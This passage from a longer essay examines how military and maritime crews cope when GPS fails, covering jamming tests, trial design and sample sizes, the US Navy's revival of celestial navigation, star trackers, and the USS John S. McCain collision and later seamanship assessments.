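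On 14 May 2026, a King Air C90 had a fatal accident on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* quotes this from the investigators' preliminary report, which does not establish that the jamming contributed to the accident.

These precautions also make it hard to surprise a military crew. The military must tell the FAA about a planned GPS outage at least 120 hours ahead, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2021), and a crew with a night slot on a jamming range can guess that its GPS will be jammed. The warning is less likely to reach civilian pilots, because their standard briefing may not include it. *Military GPS Interference Disrupts Airline Flights* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2021) explains that airline pilots train for the loss of GPS but can still become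 confused and disoriented because it happens so rarely.

Military tests have thus surprised civilian crews, although military crews were mostly warned. The Pentagon can use the civilian pilots' reports to plan later tests, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2021). But the reports cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because pilots who coped easily may not have filed one and pilots who never noticed a problem had nothing to report.

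### Jamming one aircraft without broadcasting

Direct injection avoids the problem by sending the signal to only one receiver. A simulator generates the satellite signals and any jamming or spoofing, and feeds them into the aircraft's antenna port or into a small shielded hood around the antenna. Because no signal escapes into the open air, the squadron needs no permission to broadcast. It can prepare a test in weeks, repeat it exactly, and include false signals it would never be allowed to broadcast. Ruiz and colleagues report that a test programme using these methods has covered more than 50 types of aircraft, vehicle and other equipment in recent years.

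The squadron's first tests on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker, used one simulator. The aircraft's receiver needed about 15 minutes to lock on to a clean signal before the attack could begin, and if it failed to lock on, the testers had to start again. They then added a second simulator, synchronised with the first. The first supplies a clean signal until a set moment, then stops, and the second starts sending the hostile signal while the aircraft's systems keep running.

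The squadron developed direct injection to save time, but it would also suit an experiment on crews, because every crew could lose GPS at the same point in the same task with no warning from the equipment. So far, the squadron describes using the method to follow a signal from the receiver to the cockpit displays, flight controls and weapons. The squadron also helped the Air Force's operational testers decide what to test on the MH-139 helicopter, and analysed how the helicopter's GPS behaved. Ruiz and colleagues do not report what the pilots did.

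A test in a parked aircraft could show whether the crew notices a false position on the display, but not much about flying without GPS, since the view outside never changes and the aircraft can't hit anything. Captain David Levene, an Air Force officer, has developed software called SPACE JAM for testing crews in the air. It calculates what jamming would do to an aircraft's navigation system and produces those effects in flight without transmitting anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Edwards Airmen Test GPS Jamming Tool on F-16* reports that Levene's team planned eight test flights. However, the software can only imitate effects that its developers know about. On a ship like the *Pole Star*, the distress radio would have stayed silent unless someone had thought to include it in the software.

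The Army tried something similar with communications at its Ivy Mass exercise in 2026. A device inside a division's own network disrupted satellite and mobile data links, so staff had to turn to their alternate and emergency systems (U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*). The Army can repeat the disruption, so it could compare two headquarters under the same conditions. It could also test what happens when a staff loses its connection to Maven.

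### The public results are about equipment

In an operational test in February 2024, soldiers used MAPS, a navigation system for army vehicles that combines jam-resistant GPS with other sources of position. DOT&E's short published summary, *Mounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (MAPS)*, describes it as "significantly better" than the old GPS receiver when GPS was under attack. The details are in a classified report. The summary compares the new aid with the old one and gives no result for crews without either.

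The MAPS test exposed one weakness relevant to fallback modes. MAPS has no screen of its own and relies on a separate computer to show the crew where they are. During the test, MAPS had one serious failure and the computer had three, so a crew could lose its position while MAPS was still working. DOT&E suggested adding a screen.

The handheld version, DAPS, gave less accurate positions and warnings under the most difficult attacks, according to DOT&E's *Dismounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (DAPS)*. The warnings matter as much as the positions because a soldier in featureless terrain may have no other way to notice that something is wrong. Soldiers also wanted training on adjusting the warnings' frequency and sensitivity. In a test of earlier versions, DOT&E found that squads could carry out reconnaissance under GPS attack but that the Army's training was "not sufficient".

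There is a good argument for secrecy, since an enemy could use information about which crews get lost and how quickly. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a force has reassuring data on its crews, worrying data or none. Outsiders may have even less information in future. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require, according to the congressional watchdog, GAO (2026). Two months later DOT&E stopped overseeing the GPS programme as a whole, though it still oversees parts of it (DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*).

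Published advice on testing has the same gap. Someone asked a Pentagon information service how to measure the resilience of navigation systems, and was interested in the effect on the end user. *Resiliency of GPS/GNSS/PNT System Receivers* (Park, 2025), the service's reply, is about testing receivers. The service allows four hours of research per question, so the reply may reflect which methods are easy to find more than which exist.

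### A trial with four conditions

A force could test how well crews cope by giving them the same task under four conditions. For example, vehicle crews might have to reach a series of checkpoints at night within a time limit.

| Condition | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aid working | GPS works throughout | Normal performance, and how often crews abandon a good aid |
| Aid absent from the start | Crews know they have no GPS and plan the route by map | Skill at the fallback mode |
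| Aid lost mid-task | GPS stops with an alarm halfway along the route | The added difficulty of taking over |
| Aid silently wrong | GPS drifts away from the true position with no alarm | Whether crews notice, and how soon |

Testers often leave out the first condition because nothing goes wrong in it. Without it, a crew that always distrusts its GPS would look excellent because it would catch every fault, and testers would not see the hours it would waste checking a receiver that worked.

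An invented example shows why the conditions would give different results. Suppose that 90% of crews notice when GPS is wrong without an alarm, 80% of those stop using it and take over in time, and 85% of those reach the last checkpoint. The overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.612, or about 61%. If GPS stops with an alarm that nobody can miss, the rate is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. If crews never had GPS on that run, it is 85%.

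A trial like the one on the *Pole Star*, where the crew knew what was coming and had the radar ready, measures something close to the 85%. A commander who took that figure as the chance of coping with a surprise would overestimate the chance by 24 percentage points.

On the same figures, perfect map reading would raise the overall rate from 61% to only 72%, because it would not help crews that never noticed the fault or took over too late. Getting 95% of crews to take over in time, instead of 80%, would raise it to 73%. A force that responds to a bad result with more map-reading practice may be working on the wrong step.

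The calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that crews take over equally well however the failure began. A crew that has followed a false position for 20 minutes has to work out where it is before it can continue. The testers should therefore record when each crew first questions its position, when it stops using GPS, where it is at that moment and how the run ends.

### The baseline and the retest

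The force can't judge even the 85% without an unaided baseline from crews who regularly do the task by map. Such crews may be hard to find now that nearly everyone has GPS, so the force might have to train some and keep them in practice.

To see whether skill is declining, the force should test crews when they qualify and again after several months of normal work with the aid. Because the first test is also practice, it can slow the decline, so some crews should take only the later test. If they do worse than the crews who took both, the first test probably helped, and the true decline is larger than the drop in the other crews' scores.

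### A crew can be surprised only once

Once GPS has misled a crew, the crew will check it constantly for the rest of the trial, so a second failure would only show how well suspicious people catch a fault. Each crew should therefore face only one of the two failures, chosen at random, before it has any reason to expect one. Crews in the condition with GPS working should be just as unsuspecting, because suspicious crews would raise too many false alarms. Every crew can still do the run without GPS afterwards, because that condition does not depend on surprise.

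The first crew to face a surprise failure may also tell the rest of the squadron about it, and later runs would then no longer be a fair test. The testers could run all the crews on the same night, or vary when the failure happens and include plenty of runs where nothing fails. For the retest months later, they would need new crews for the surprise conditions, drawn from people who have used the aid for equally long.

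Surprise tests also have to be safe. The force could tell crews that faults may occur at some point during the year's training without saying when. An observer with reliable position data would travel with each crew and step in before anyone got hurt, and the testers would count any run that needed this as a failure. Keeping the observer's data reliable is much easier with direct injection or software than with a real jammer, which would affect the observer's receiver too.

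### How many crews it takes

Suppose 20 crews lose GPS and all of them cope. That sounds convincing, but it would happen about one time in 20 even if the true failure rate were 14%, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Statisticians call 14% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With *n* crews and no failures, it is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A force would need 59 crews without a single failure to get the bound on the failure rate down to 5%, and 299 to get it down to 1%. A handful of successful runs at White Sands therefore provides little evidence about rare failures.

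Comparing two groups takes more crews than people tend to expect. The usual approximation for the number in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference that does not exist at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of finding one that does at 80%. Distinguishing 90% success from 70% takes 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60 crews in each group, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes nearly 200 in each.

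Each crew counts as one result, so 60 crews of four soldiers provide 60 results, not 240. Testers also learn less from crews that go out on the same night in the same weather than from crews tested separately.

The three conditions that need unsuspecting crews would take 180 crews at 60 each, not counting the baseline group or the new crews for the retest. Few forces could spare that many for one trial. Measuring distance and time, instead of just success or failure, would reduce the number needed. If two groups differ by a full standard deviation in how far they stray from the route, about 16 crews in each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

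Recording each step separately also helps. In the invented example, 68% of crews succeed after an obvious fault and 61% after a silent one. Detecting that difference from the final results alone would take more than 700 crews in each group. But if the trial also recorded whether each crew questioned its position, 60 crews would give a usable estimate of the share that did not, which is one in ten in the example.

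Forces could also collect the data gradually. The US Space Force already has a squadron that jams GPS to train American and allied troops (White, in *Navigation Warfare*), and DIESEL brought over 1,000 people to a range full of jammers. If the organisers of such exercises chose at random which crews lost GPS and when, and recorded what each crew did next, a few years of ordinary training could supply the 60 crews per group.

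## Celestial navigation as a fallback for GPS

When the *Pole Star* lost GPS, its crew could steer by radar because Flamborough Head was in range. In mid-ocean, where there is no land in range, the traditional fallback is celestial navigation, in which a navigator works out the ship's position from the height of the Sun, Moon, planets or stars above the horizon. An enemy cannot jam or spoof this method. The US Navy stopped teaching it for several years and then brought it back, so its experience gives some idea of how hard it is to rebuild a fallback skill.

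### From a sextant reading to a line on the chart

At any moment, the Sun is directly above one point on the Earth, called its ground position. An observer there sees it 90° above the horizon, and it appears one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) lower for every nautical mile the observer is from that point. A navigator who measures the Sun's angle above the horizon, or altitude, can therefore work out the distance to the ground position, and must be somewhere on a circle of that radius around it. Measuring another celestial body's altitude gives a second circle. The two circles cross at two points, usually so far apart that the navigator knows which is right.

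These circles can be thousands of miles across, so the navigator draws only the short piece that passes near the ship. *Sight Reduction*, a chapter of the US government's navigation manual, sets out the procedure. The navigator measures the Sun's angle above the horizon with a sextant, which uses mirrors to bring the Sun's image down to the horizon. Someone else can note the time to the second, as cadets do on a Cal Poly training cruise.

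The navigator corrects the angle for the sextant's error, the bending of light in the air and the height of the observer's eye. According to the manual's *Appendices*, the height correction is 0.97 minutes of arc times the square root of the height in feet. An observer 100 feet above the water who forgot this correction would draw the line almost ten nautical miles out of place.

Next, the navigator looks up the Sun's ground position at that second in an almanac, a book of tables that comes out every year. The almanac gives the declination, which is the latitude of the ground position, and how far west of Greenwich it lies. The navigator then chooses an assumed position, a convenient point near where the ship ought to be, and calculates what the Sun's altitude would have been from there:

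sin *Hc* = sin *L* × sin *d* + cos *L* × cos *d* × cos *LHA*

*Hc* is the computed altitude, *L* the assumed latitude and *d* the declination. *LHA*, the local hour angle, is how far west of the assumed position the ground position lies. Suppose the assumed latitude is 40° N and the time is two hours after local noon in late May, when the declination is about 20° N. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so the local hour angle is 30°:

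sin *Hc* = 0.6428 × 0.3420 + 0.7660 × 0.9397 × 0.8660 ≈ 0.8433

The computed altitude is therefore about 57°29′. If the corrected sextant reading is 57°35′, the Sun was 6′ higher than it would have appeared from the assumed position, so the ship is 6 nautical miles nearer the ground position. Navigators call this difference the intercept.

A second formula gives the Sun's direction from the assumed position:

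cos *Z* = (sin *d* − sin *L* × sin *Hc*) / (cos *L* × cos *Hc*)

Here *Z* is about 119°, measured from north. The Sun is in the west after noon, so its bearing is 360° − 119°, or 241°. The navigator measures 6 miles from the assumed position along that bearing and draws a line through that point at right angles to the bearing. The ship is somewhere on this line.

To find where the ship is on a line of position, the navigator needs a second line that crosses it. At dusk, another star will provide one within minutes. During the day, the navigator may have to wait until the Sun's bearing has changed by at least 30°, then shift the earlier line along the ship's course by the distance sailed in between. This running fix is less accurate because it includes any errors from steering or from current that the navigator did not allow for.

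### Why the clock matters

The Earth turns 15° an hour, or one minute of arc every four seconds. A clock that is four seconds wrong therefore shifts the calculated longitude by 1′, which is one nautical mile at the equator and about three-quarters of a nautical mile at 40° N. A clock that is a minute wrong shifts it by 15′. If the clock is fast, the ship appears too far west.

The navigator cannot see an error in time on the chart, because it moves every line east or west by the same amount and the lines still cross at one point. A sextant that always reads slightly too high is easier to deal with. It moves each line towards the star that produced it, so three stars spaced evenly around the horizon give a triangle centred on the correct position. *Navigational Errors*, another chapter of the manual, explains that spacing the stars this way does not remove an error in time.

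A navigator who sets the clock by a spoofed GPS receiver could then calculate the wrong longitude from celestial sights. An ordinary watch that is checked regularly is safer. Latitude is less vulnerable because the navigator can get it from the Sun's greatest height at noon without knowing the exact time.

### Good enough for an ocean, too coarse for a strait

*Navigational Errors* says an experienced observer in favourable conditions should seldom be more than 2 miles out. But a single line of position can contain 30 or more small errors, and if they add up instead of cancelling, the result can be several times worse without anyone making a mistake. A Naval Academy instructor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* put a skilled navigator's accuracy at about 1.5 miles. GPS is accurate to within yards, so a celestial fix is hundreds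 of times less accurate.

A 2-mile error hardly matters when the nearest rock is 500 miles away, but it would be disastrous in a harbour channel a few hundred metres wide. If the ship fired at map coordinates on shore, its shells would also miss by about as much as it had misjudged its own position. *The Accuracy Of Astronomical / Celestial Navigation*, an enthusiast's guide from Astro Navigation Demystified, notes that American and British naval navigators learn to call a celestial result an "observed position" and not a fix.

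Much of the GPS interference that ships encounter is near land. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than 1,000 commercial vessels on one day in March 2026, using jamming and similar methods in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. The shipping lanes through Hormuz are about 2 miles wide, so an error in a celestial position could put a ship in the wrong lane. Radar and bearings on landmarks are much better there. Small jammers also can't reach far out to sea. A British official cited by Naval Technology said that a 1.5-watt transmitter could block GPS for 30 km.

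Celestial navigation is therefore most useful against rarer failures, such as the destruction of satellites or the loss of a ship's own electricity. Lieutenant Alex Reardon, who taught the subject at the Naval Academy, said in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* that flooding in the generators had once cut all power on his ship, and that it was "a little bit scary" to be in that position without being comfortable with celestial navigation.

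Celestial navigation can also help a crew notice that GPS is wrong. A navigator taking sights aboard the *Pole Star* could easily have rejected a position 22 km away. But a spoofed position only half a mile off would be well within the normal error of a sextant, so even a well-practised navigator would not detect it.

### Twelve hours without a position

To take an accurate sight, the navigator has to see both the celestial body and the horizon below it. The horizon is usually too dark at night, and the stars are not visible by day. Ocean Navigator explains that stars and horizon are visible together only briefly at dawn and dusk, roughly between the stages that almanacs call civil and nautical twilight. Cloud during that time can prevent the navigator from taking a star sight.

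Between fixes, the crew relies on dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last fix and the course, speed and time since then. The errors grow steadily. A ship that steers one degree off course at 16 knots will be about 3.4 miles to one side after 12 hours, and an unnoticed current of half a knot will carry it 6 miles in the same time. A navigator who corrects the course at dusk may not learn until dawn whether the correction was right.

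### How the US Navy dropped the subject and brought it back

Published accounts give different dates for the end of celestial training because the Navy ended it in stages.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy cuts its full course |
| 2000 | The Navy's officer training programme at universities stops teaching it |
| 2006 | The Navy ends celestial training in the fleet |
| 2011 | Training returns for ships' navigators and their assistants |
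| 2015 | The Academy adds a three-hour introduction |
| 2017 | Basic lessons return for other junior ship's officers and for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate |

*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement, says the Academy removed celestial navigation in 2006, while the Los Angeles Times gives 1998. The two dates probably refer to different events. HeraldNet reports that the Academy dropped the training "altogether" in 2006, which suggests that some teaching had continued after the full course ended.

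Dropping celestial navigation training was reasonable at the time. Ships were getting the Voyage Management System, an electronic chart that combines GPS, radar and other sources, and it was complicated to learn. Rear Admiral Michael White, then head of Navy training, explained in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* that "we don't have infinite training time available". Later versions were easier to use, which freed some time. The Navy brought the training back partly because White wanted officers to understand the fundamentals, and partly because of worries about GPS jamming and hacking.

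The US Merchant Marine Academy never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its lessons. gCaptain, a shipping news site, has also reported on merchant cadets helping the Navy regain practice with the sextant.

Merchant academies had less freedom to drop celestial navigation. Students at the Maine Maritime Academy need it for a Coast Guard deck officer's licence, according to Ocean Navigator. STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, also requires deck officers on larger merchant ships to be able to find their position from celestial bodies. The Navy was bound by neither rule and could cut the course whenever it needed the hours. A force that wants to keep a fallback skill through decades of disuse might do well to require it for some qualification.

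Officers who hold a licence do not necessarily practise celestial navigation, though. The US Coast Guard Academy also dropped the subject, from 2005 to 2008, and later restored it. The service's largest ships must officially stay proficient, but an article for the U.S. Naval Institute complained that most sextants get more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers.

### Three hours of lectures

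When the Naval Academy brought back celestial navigation, students got only three hours of slides, homework and tests within a broader navigation course. "They do not learn to use the sextant," an Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator. Peter Hogan, a student, said the classes taught the theory well but thought a person could spend a whole year learning to use a sextant in practice. Reardon warned that even a skilled navigator might be off by several miles.

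Arneson reports that nearly 600 students also took part in summer cruises on small training vessels, where they saw the method in use. The Navy's surface warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, gave officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. From the three-hour course, future officers probably learned enough to know that the fallback existed and that someone on the ship should be able to use it.

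Practice at sea has been the weaker part. Since 2015 the Navy's rules have required every ship to complete a set of celestial observations and calculations each day. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the navigator course at Newport, has asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half had. Most students admitted that celestial navigation was the first thing they gave up when administrative work piled up. The count was informal and O'Donnell wants more practice, but students had little reason to deny having done a required task.

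By 2026 the Navy's navigator course had grown from five weeks to seven and included a trip to a planetarium, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The pass rate among enlisted students rose by 17%. The commander of the surface fleet has also ordered ships to practise celestial navigation on every ocean crossing, although ships can easily neglect such an order, as they did the older rule. O'Donnell told the department that graduates brag about "navigating 3,000 miles with no GPS", but the article gives no figures for their accuracy.

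### The *Essex* crosses half the Pacific

The best public evidence of proficiency comes from the USS *Essex*, an amphibious assault ship that sailed from Hawaii to California in February 2022 without electronic navigation on the bridge. O'Donnell joined the ship to help its navigator, Caroline Stanton (now Chlaupek). They ruled out GPS, the electronic chart and even the Navy's software for celestial calculations. For more than 1,800 miles, the crew took sights with a sextant and plotted them on paper.

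The ship drifted 5 miles off its planned track on the first day. O'Donnell and Chlaupek write that it stayed within 2 miles for the rest of the voyage, and that the crew was plotting within 1 mile by San Diego. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* gives a slightly worse result, an average of 2 miles off track for the whole crossing. Both results are about the accuracy the navigation manual gives for an experienced observer.

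The crew went about 12 hours each night without a fix, and cloud twice extended the gap to more than 15 hours. O'Donnell and Chlaupek found this "gut-wrenching" after years of constant GPS updates. The calculations alone took three to four hours a day, and both were on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day. An ordinary ship has one navigator, who usually has several other jobs, and it would not have the Navy's leading instructor aboard when its GPS failed.

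The crew was also unusually well prepared. Stanton had trained the junior officers and quartermasters before and during the deployment. They had kept practice plots from San Diego to Guam and from Japan to Hawaii and compared them with GPS. Like the *Pole Star*'s crew, they knew exactly when they would lose the electronics. Sailors elsewhere in the ship watched its GPS position and would have stepped in if it had strayed 10 miles from its track. The voyage shows only that a prepared crew with expert help can cross an ocean this way.

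Distance from the planned track is also an imperfect measure of skill. A navigator may know precisely where the ship is when it is 2 miles off track, and a ship may be exactly on track by luck. Because the *Essex* kept a GPS log throughout, the Navy could calculate the error in every celestial fix. Publishing those errors, along with the same figures from a ship that had not rehearsed, would give a much better measure of skill across the fleet. The destroyer USS *Porter* made a similar Atlantic crossing in June 2023, so the Navy may already have some of the data.

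### Handing the arithmetic to a computer

The Navy's software, STELLA, does most of the calculation, but the navigator still takes the sight and notes the time. O'Donnell and Chlaupek believe that any graduate of the navigator course could navigate with STELLA and paper charts. They suggest that ships work up to doing everything by hand. A crew could begin by unplugging the GPS receiver from its emergency navigation laptop and typing in positions from celestial fixes for a few days.

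STELLA needs a working computer but no radio signal, so it would work under jamming but not in a blackout. Navigators who always used it would probably get worse at the arithmetic, much as Volz's students struggled with a slide rule after using a tablet. That loss may be tolerable, because the Navy has printed forms that take a navigator through the calculation line by line, and the Army's research on forgetting suggests that such a guide makes a task much easier to retain. A form helps less with holding a star on the horizon from a rolling deck, which navigators still do themselves when they use STELLA.

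A ship has to keep the form on board, along with the sextant, a reliable watch, plotting sheets, tables and the current year's almanac. *Celestial Navigation as the Emergency GNSS Backup* (Liubarets, 2024) proposes using the method as an emergency fallback on merchant ships, where a small crew would have to look after all this equipment.

### Star trackers

A star tracker, a camera that recognises stars and measures their directions automatically, also replaces the person at the sextant. The SR-71, an American spy plane of the Cold War, carried one. According to Laine's *Advanced Celestial Navigation Systems* (2018), an error of one second of arc, a sixtieth of a minute, moves a position by only about 30 metres. A good tracker could therefore in principle be far more accurate than a sextant.

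The practical difficulty is knowing which way is down. A sextant uses the horizon, but a camera in a rolling ship or a banking aircraft needs another reference. An error of one minute of arc in the vertical puts the position out by a nautical mile, however precisely the tracker has measured the stars. Designers therefore combine trackers with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. Draper, the American laboratory where Laine worked, has developed a method that doesn't require knowing the vertical. It measures how much the atmosphere bends the light of stars near the horizon, but its accuracy depends on knowing the density of the air.

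Reed, who writes about traditional navigation, points out that automated systems such as star trackers also depend more critically on exact time than manual methods do. The Earth's rotation moves a point on the equator about 460 metres in one second. To stay within 30 metres there, a tracker's clock has to be right to about a fifteenth of a second, whereas a sextant navigator can accept an error of several seconds. A tracker that took its time from GPS would still be partly vulnerable to the loss of GPS.

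Cloud remains a problem, though software is getting better at handling partly hidden skies. *SIGNN++* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that identifies stars in photographs taken from the ground, even when they are blurred or partly clouded. It calculates which way the camera is pointing, which helps with steering but does not by itself give a position. *Navigation via space junk, magnetic fields, and gravity* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that Honeywell is working on navigation by objects in orbit, including space junk. These objects are much closer than stars, so where they appear against the stars depends on where the observer is. In principle, a navigator could use them to find a position without measuring the vertical precisely.

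### A fallback that needs a fallback

Automating celestial navigation still leaves the crew dependent on equipment, but an enemy would find that equipment harder to attack from a distance. A ship with GPS and a star tracker is safer than a ship with GPS alone, as long as the two do not fail together. Both could fail if they lose power in the same flood, rely on the same clock or send their positions to the same electronic chart. A separate battery, clock and screen would help with these problems, but a better tracker would not.

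The effect on the crew is harder to avoid. Bainbridge's argument about automation applies to the backup too, because the more reliable the tracker is, the less reason anyone has to pick up a sextant. The crew may also stop noticing errors. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *USNO Celestial Navigation Algorithms* describes a method that takes sights from either a sextant or a tracker and calculates the ship's course and speed as well as its position. The mathematics is better than a navigator could do with a pencil. But a wrong clock would still produce a plausible, false answer, and someone who had only ever read the result from a screen would have little idea what to check.

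A ship could use the tracker for routine fixes and still have a quartermaster take one Sun sight a day, timed with a separate watch. The sight would be too coarse to correct the tracker, but it would reveal a large error in either the tracker or GPS and keep somebody on board in practice with the sextant.

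## Accidents and combat in which crews had to take over

Unlike the crews of the *Pole Star* and the *Essex*, who knew when they would lose their electronics, crews in accidents get no warning. Investigators can often work out what each person did almost to the second, and their reports help to show which of the four steps failed: noticing the problem, deciding to stop using the aid, taking over in time, or doing the task by hand. Some of the wider lessons that journalists and scholars have drawn from the same events go well beyond the official findings.

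### The USS *John S. McCain*

Early on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ruled out a fault in the destroyer's steering or propulsion, according to findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

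A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional controls with a touchscreen system for steering and speed. The system reported more than 60 steering faults in August 2017 alone, and most of its alerts were false alarms. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, describe how the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust the system. Less than an hour before the collision, after another false alarm, he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode, which removed some of the automation. Soule recounts in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* that Sanchez thought this mode linked the wheel more directly to the steering, and that other captains had told him they also preferred it.

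In the normal mode, two sailors had to press buttons to move steering from one console to another, but in backup manual mode a sailor at any console could take it alone. The designers wanted sailors elsewhere in the ship to be able to steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez was using backup manual mode to avoid false alarms, which left his crew without the two-person check they would soon need.

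| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:19 | Sanchez sees the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He orders a sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over the speed. |
| 5:20:39 | The helmsman turns the wheel, gets no response and reports a loss of steering. Someone has moved the steering to the lee helm by mistake. |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at a backup station in the stern press an emergency button and take the steering. |
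| Seconds later | A sailor on the bridge presses the matching button there and takes it back. |
| 5:23:27 | The stern station regains the steering. |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide. |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to offset the current. When he lost the steering, that correction stopped and the ship began to drift left. A second mistake made the turn much sharper. The throttles for the destroyer's two propellers normally move together, or are "ganged", but they became unlinked during the transfer. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept pushing the ship round.

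Nobody noticed the mismatch for over a minute, although displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge. A sailor with two physical levers might have felt that one was further forward than the other. The NTSB, quoted by Task & Purpose, pointed out that the touchscreen gave no such feedback.

The crew noticed a problem within seconds but thought the steering had failed, when it was working normally at the next console. Each screen showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text. Pressing the emergency button at the helm would have brought the steering back, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have prevented the collision. The helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped the step of pressing it because she believed the ship was already in backup manual mode. The NTSB found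 that she was right about the mode, but the button would still have helped.

The crew of the USS John S. McCain spent nearly three minutes trying to take over steering, and the stern station had control for only the last 31 seconds before the collision. Its console had been set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder first swung the wrong way when the sailors there took over, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

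Most of these sailors had never learned the skill, so they had not lost it through disuse. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times. The sailor at the lee helm and the sailor supervising both positions were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. The chief petty officer responsible for training them had received at most an hour's instruction. Sailors could qualify without showing that they could transfer control between consoles, and the ship's written procedures did not explain how to do it. The Navy's technical manual did not mention the button that linked the throttles, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The 14 people on the bridge had also averaged about five hours of rest in the previous day.

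NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the crew's errors and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. The NTSB separately found that the touchscreen's design made such errors more likely.

Miller and colleagues go further, arguing that the Navy punished sailors for failing to master a flawed system that the Navy itself did not fully understand. A Navy spokesman told them there was no single cause and blamed human error made worse by complacency and overconfidence. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to earlier flaws in how the military develops and buys software. All three accounts accept roughly the same events and disagree mainly about who should have prevented them.

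### Levers instead of touchscreens

The Navy kept the system but told every destroyer captain to give steering and speed to separate sailors whenever they used it. Sanchez had ordered the same thing, but the NTSB objected that he did so close to other ships, when a mistake left little time to recover. In 2018 the Navy also began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between consoles. The NTSB wanted ships to stay in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, according to Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*.

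In a Navy survey, crews asked most often for physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was responsible for buying ships, conceded that the Navy had made the controls "overly complex" (USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019)). The Navy planned to install physical throttles on 32 destroyers over seven years and to include them in new destroyers. It also set out to make controls more alike within each class of ship, which should help sailors on loan from other ships.

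### The Navy tests 164 junior officers

Another American destroyer, the USS *Fitzgerald*, also had a fatal collision that summer. It did not have the *McCain*'s touchscreen system, so the Navy had reason to suspect a wider weakness in seamanship. From January to March 2018, the Navy tested 164 officers in simulators. All were on their first tour at sea and had qualified as officer of the deck, the person in charge of the ship during a watch.

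In a US Navy review of basic seamanship, 27 of the 164 people assessed (16%) finished with "no concerns", 108 (66%) with "some concerns" and 29 (18%) with "significant concerns", according to Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018). Most knew the rules for avoiding collisions but struggled to apply them, especially in poor visibility. Many had trouble using radar. Most kept clear of other ships, but those who got into immediate danger often could not get out of it.

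The test was unusually well designed. *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019) reports that the Navy chose the officers at random from 61 ships and that all of them took part. Some ships tried to send their most experienced officers instead, but Vice Admiral Richard Brown told The Washington Times (2018) that the Navy refused. The assessors came from outside each officer's chain of command. Based on the 164 officers tested, the share of all such officers whose performance would raise significant concerns was probably between 12% and 24%.

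Those 29 officers probably should not have qualified, according to officials cited in GAO's *Navy Readiness*. Captains decided for themselves when an officer was ready, and some officers had qualified without standing a watch at sea. Much of the problem was therefore that officers had never learned the skills. In 2003 the Navy had replaced a six-month course for new officers with software to study aboard ship, saving about $50 million a year. It went back to classrooms and simulators in late 2010, so the software cannot directly explain the 2018 results, though some of the officers assessed that year may have had supervisors who learned from it.

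Cunha and Dearth found that officers with more days on the bridge and more practice at difficult manoeuvres scored higher. The time since their last course in managing a bridge team made no significant difference. This result is weak evidence against skill decay, because the survey recorded experience only in broad categories and collected little information about recent practice.

The Navy planned to triple the required hours of ship-driving training, from 174 to 535. In some cases, students who had taken a trial version of a new course but had never been to sea did better than qualified officers with more than a year at sea, though only 18 students were tested. The Navy assessed 38 more officers in 2019 and found no improvement on 2018, but these officers had trained before the new courses began.

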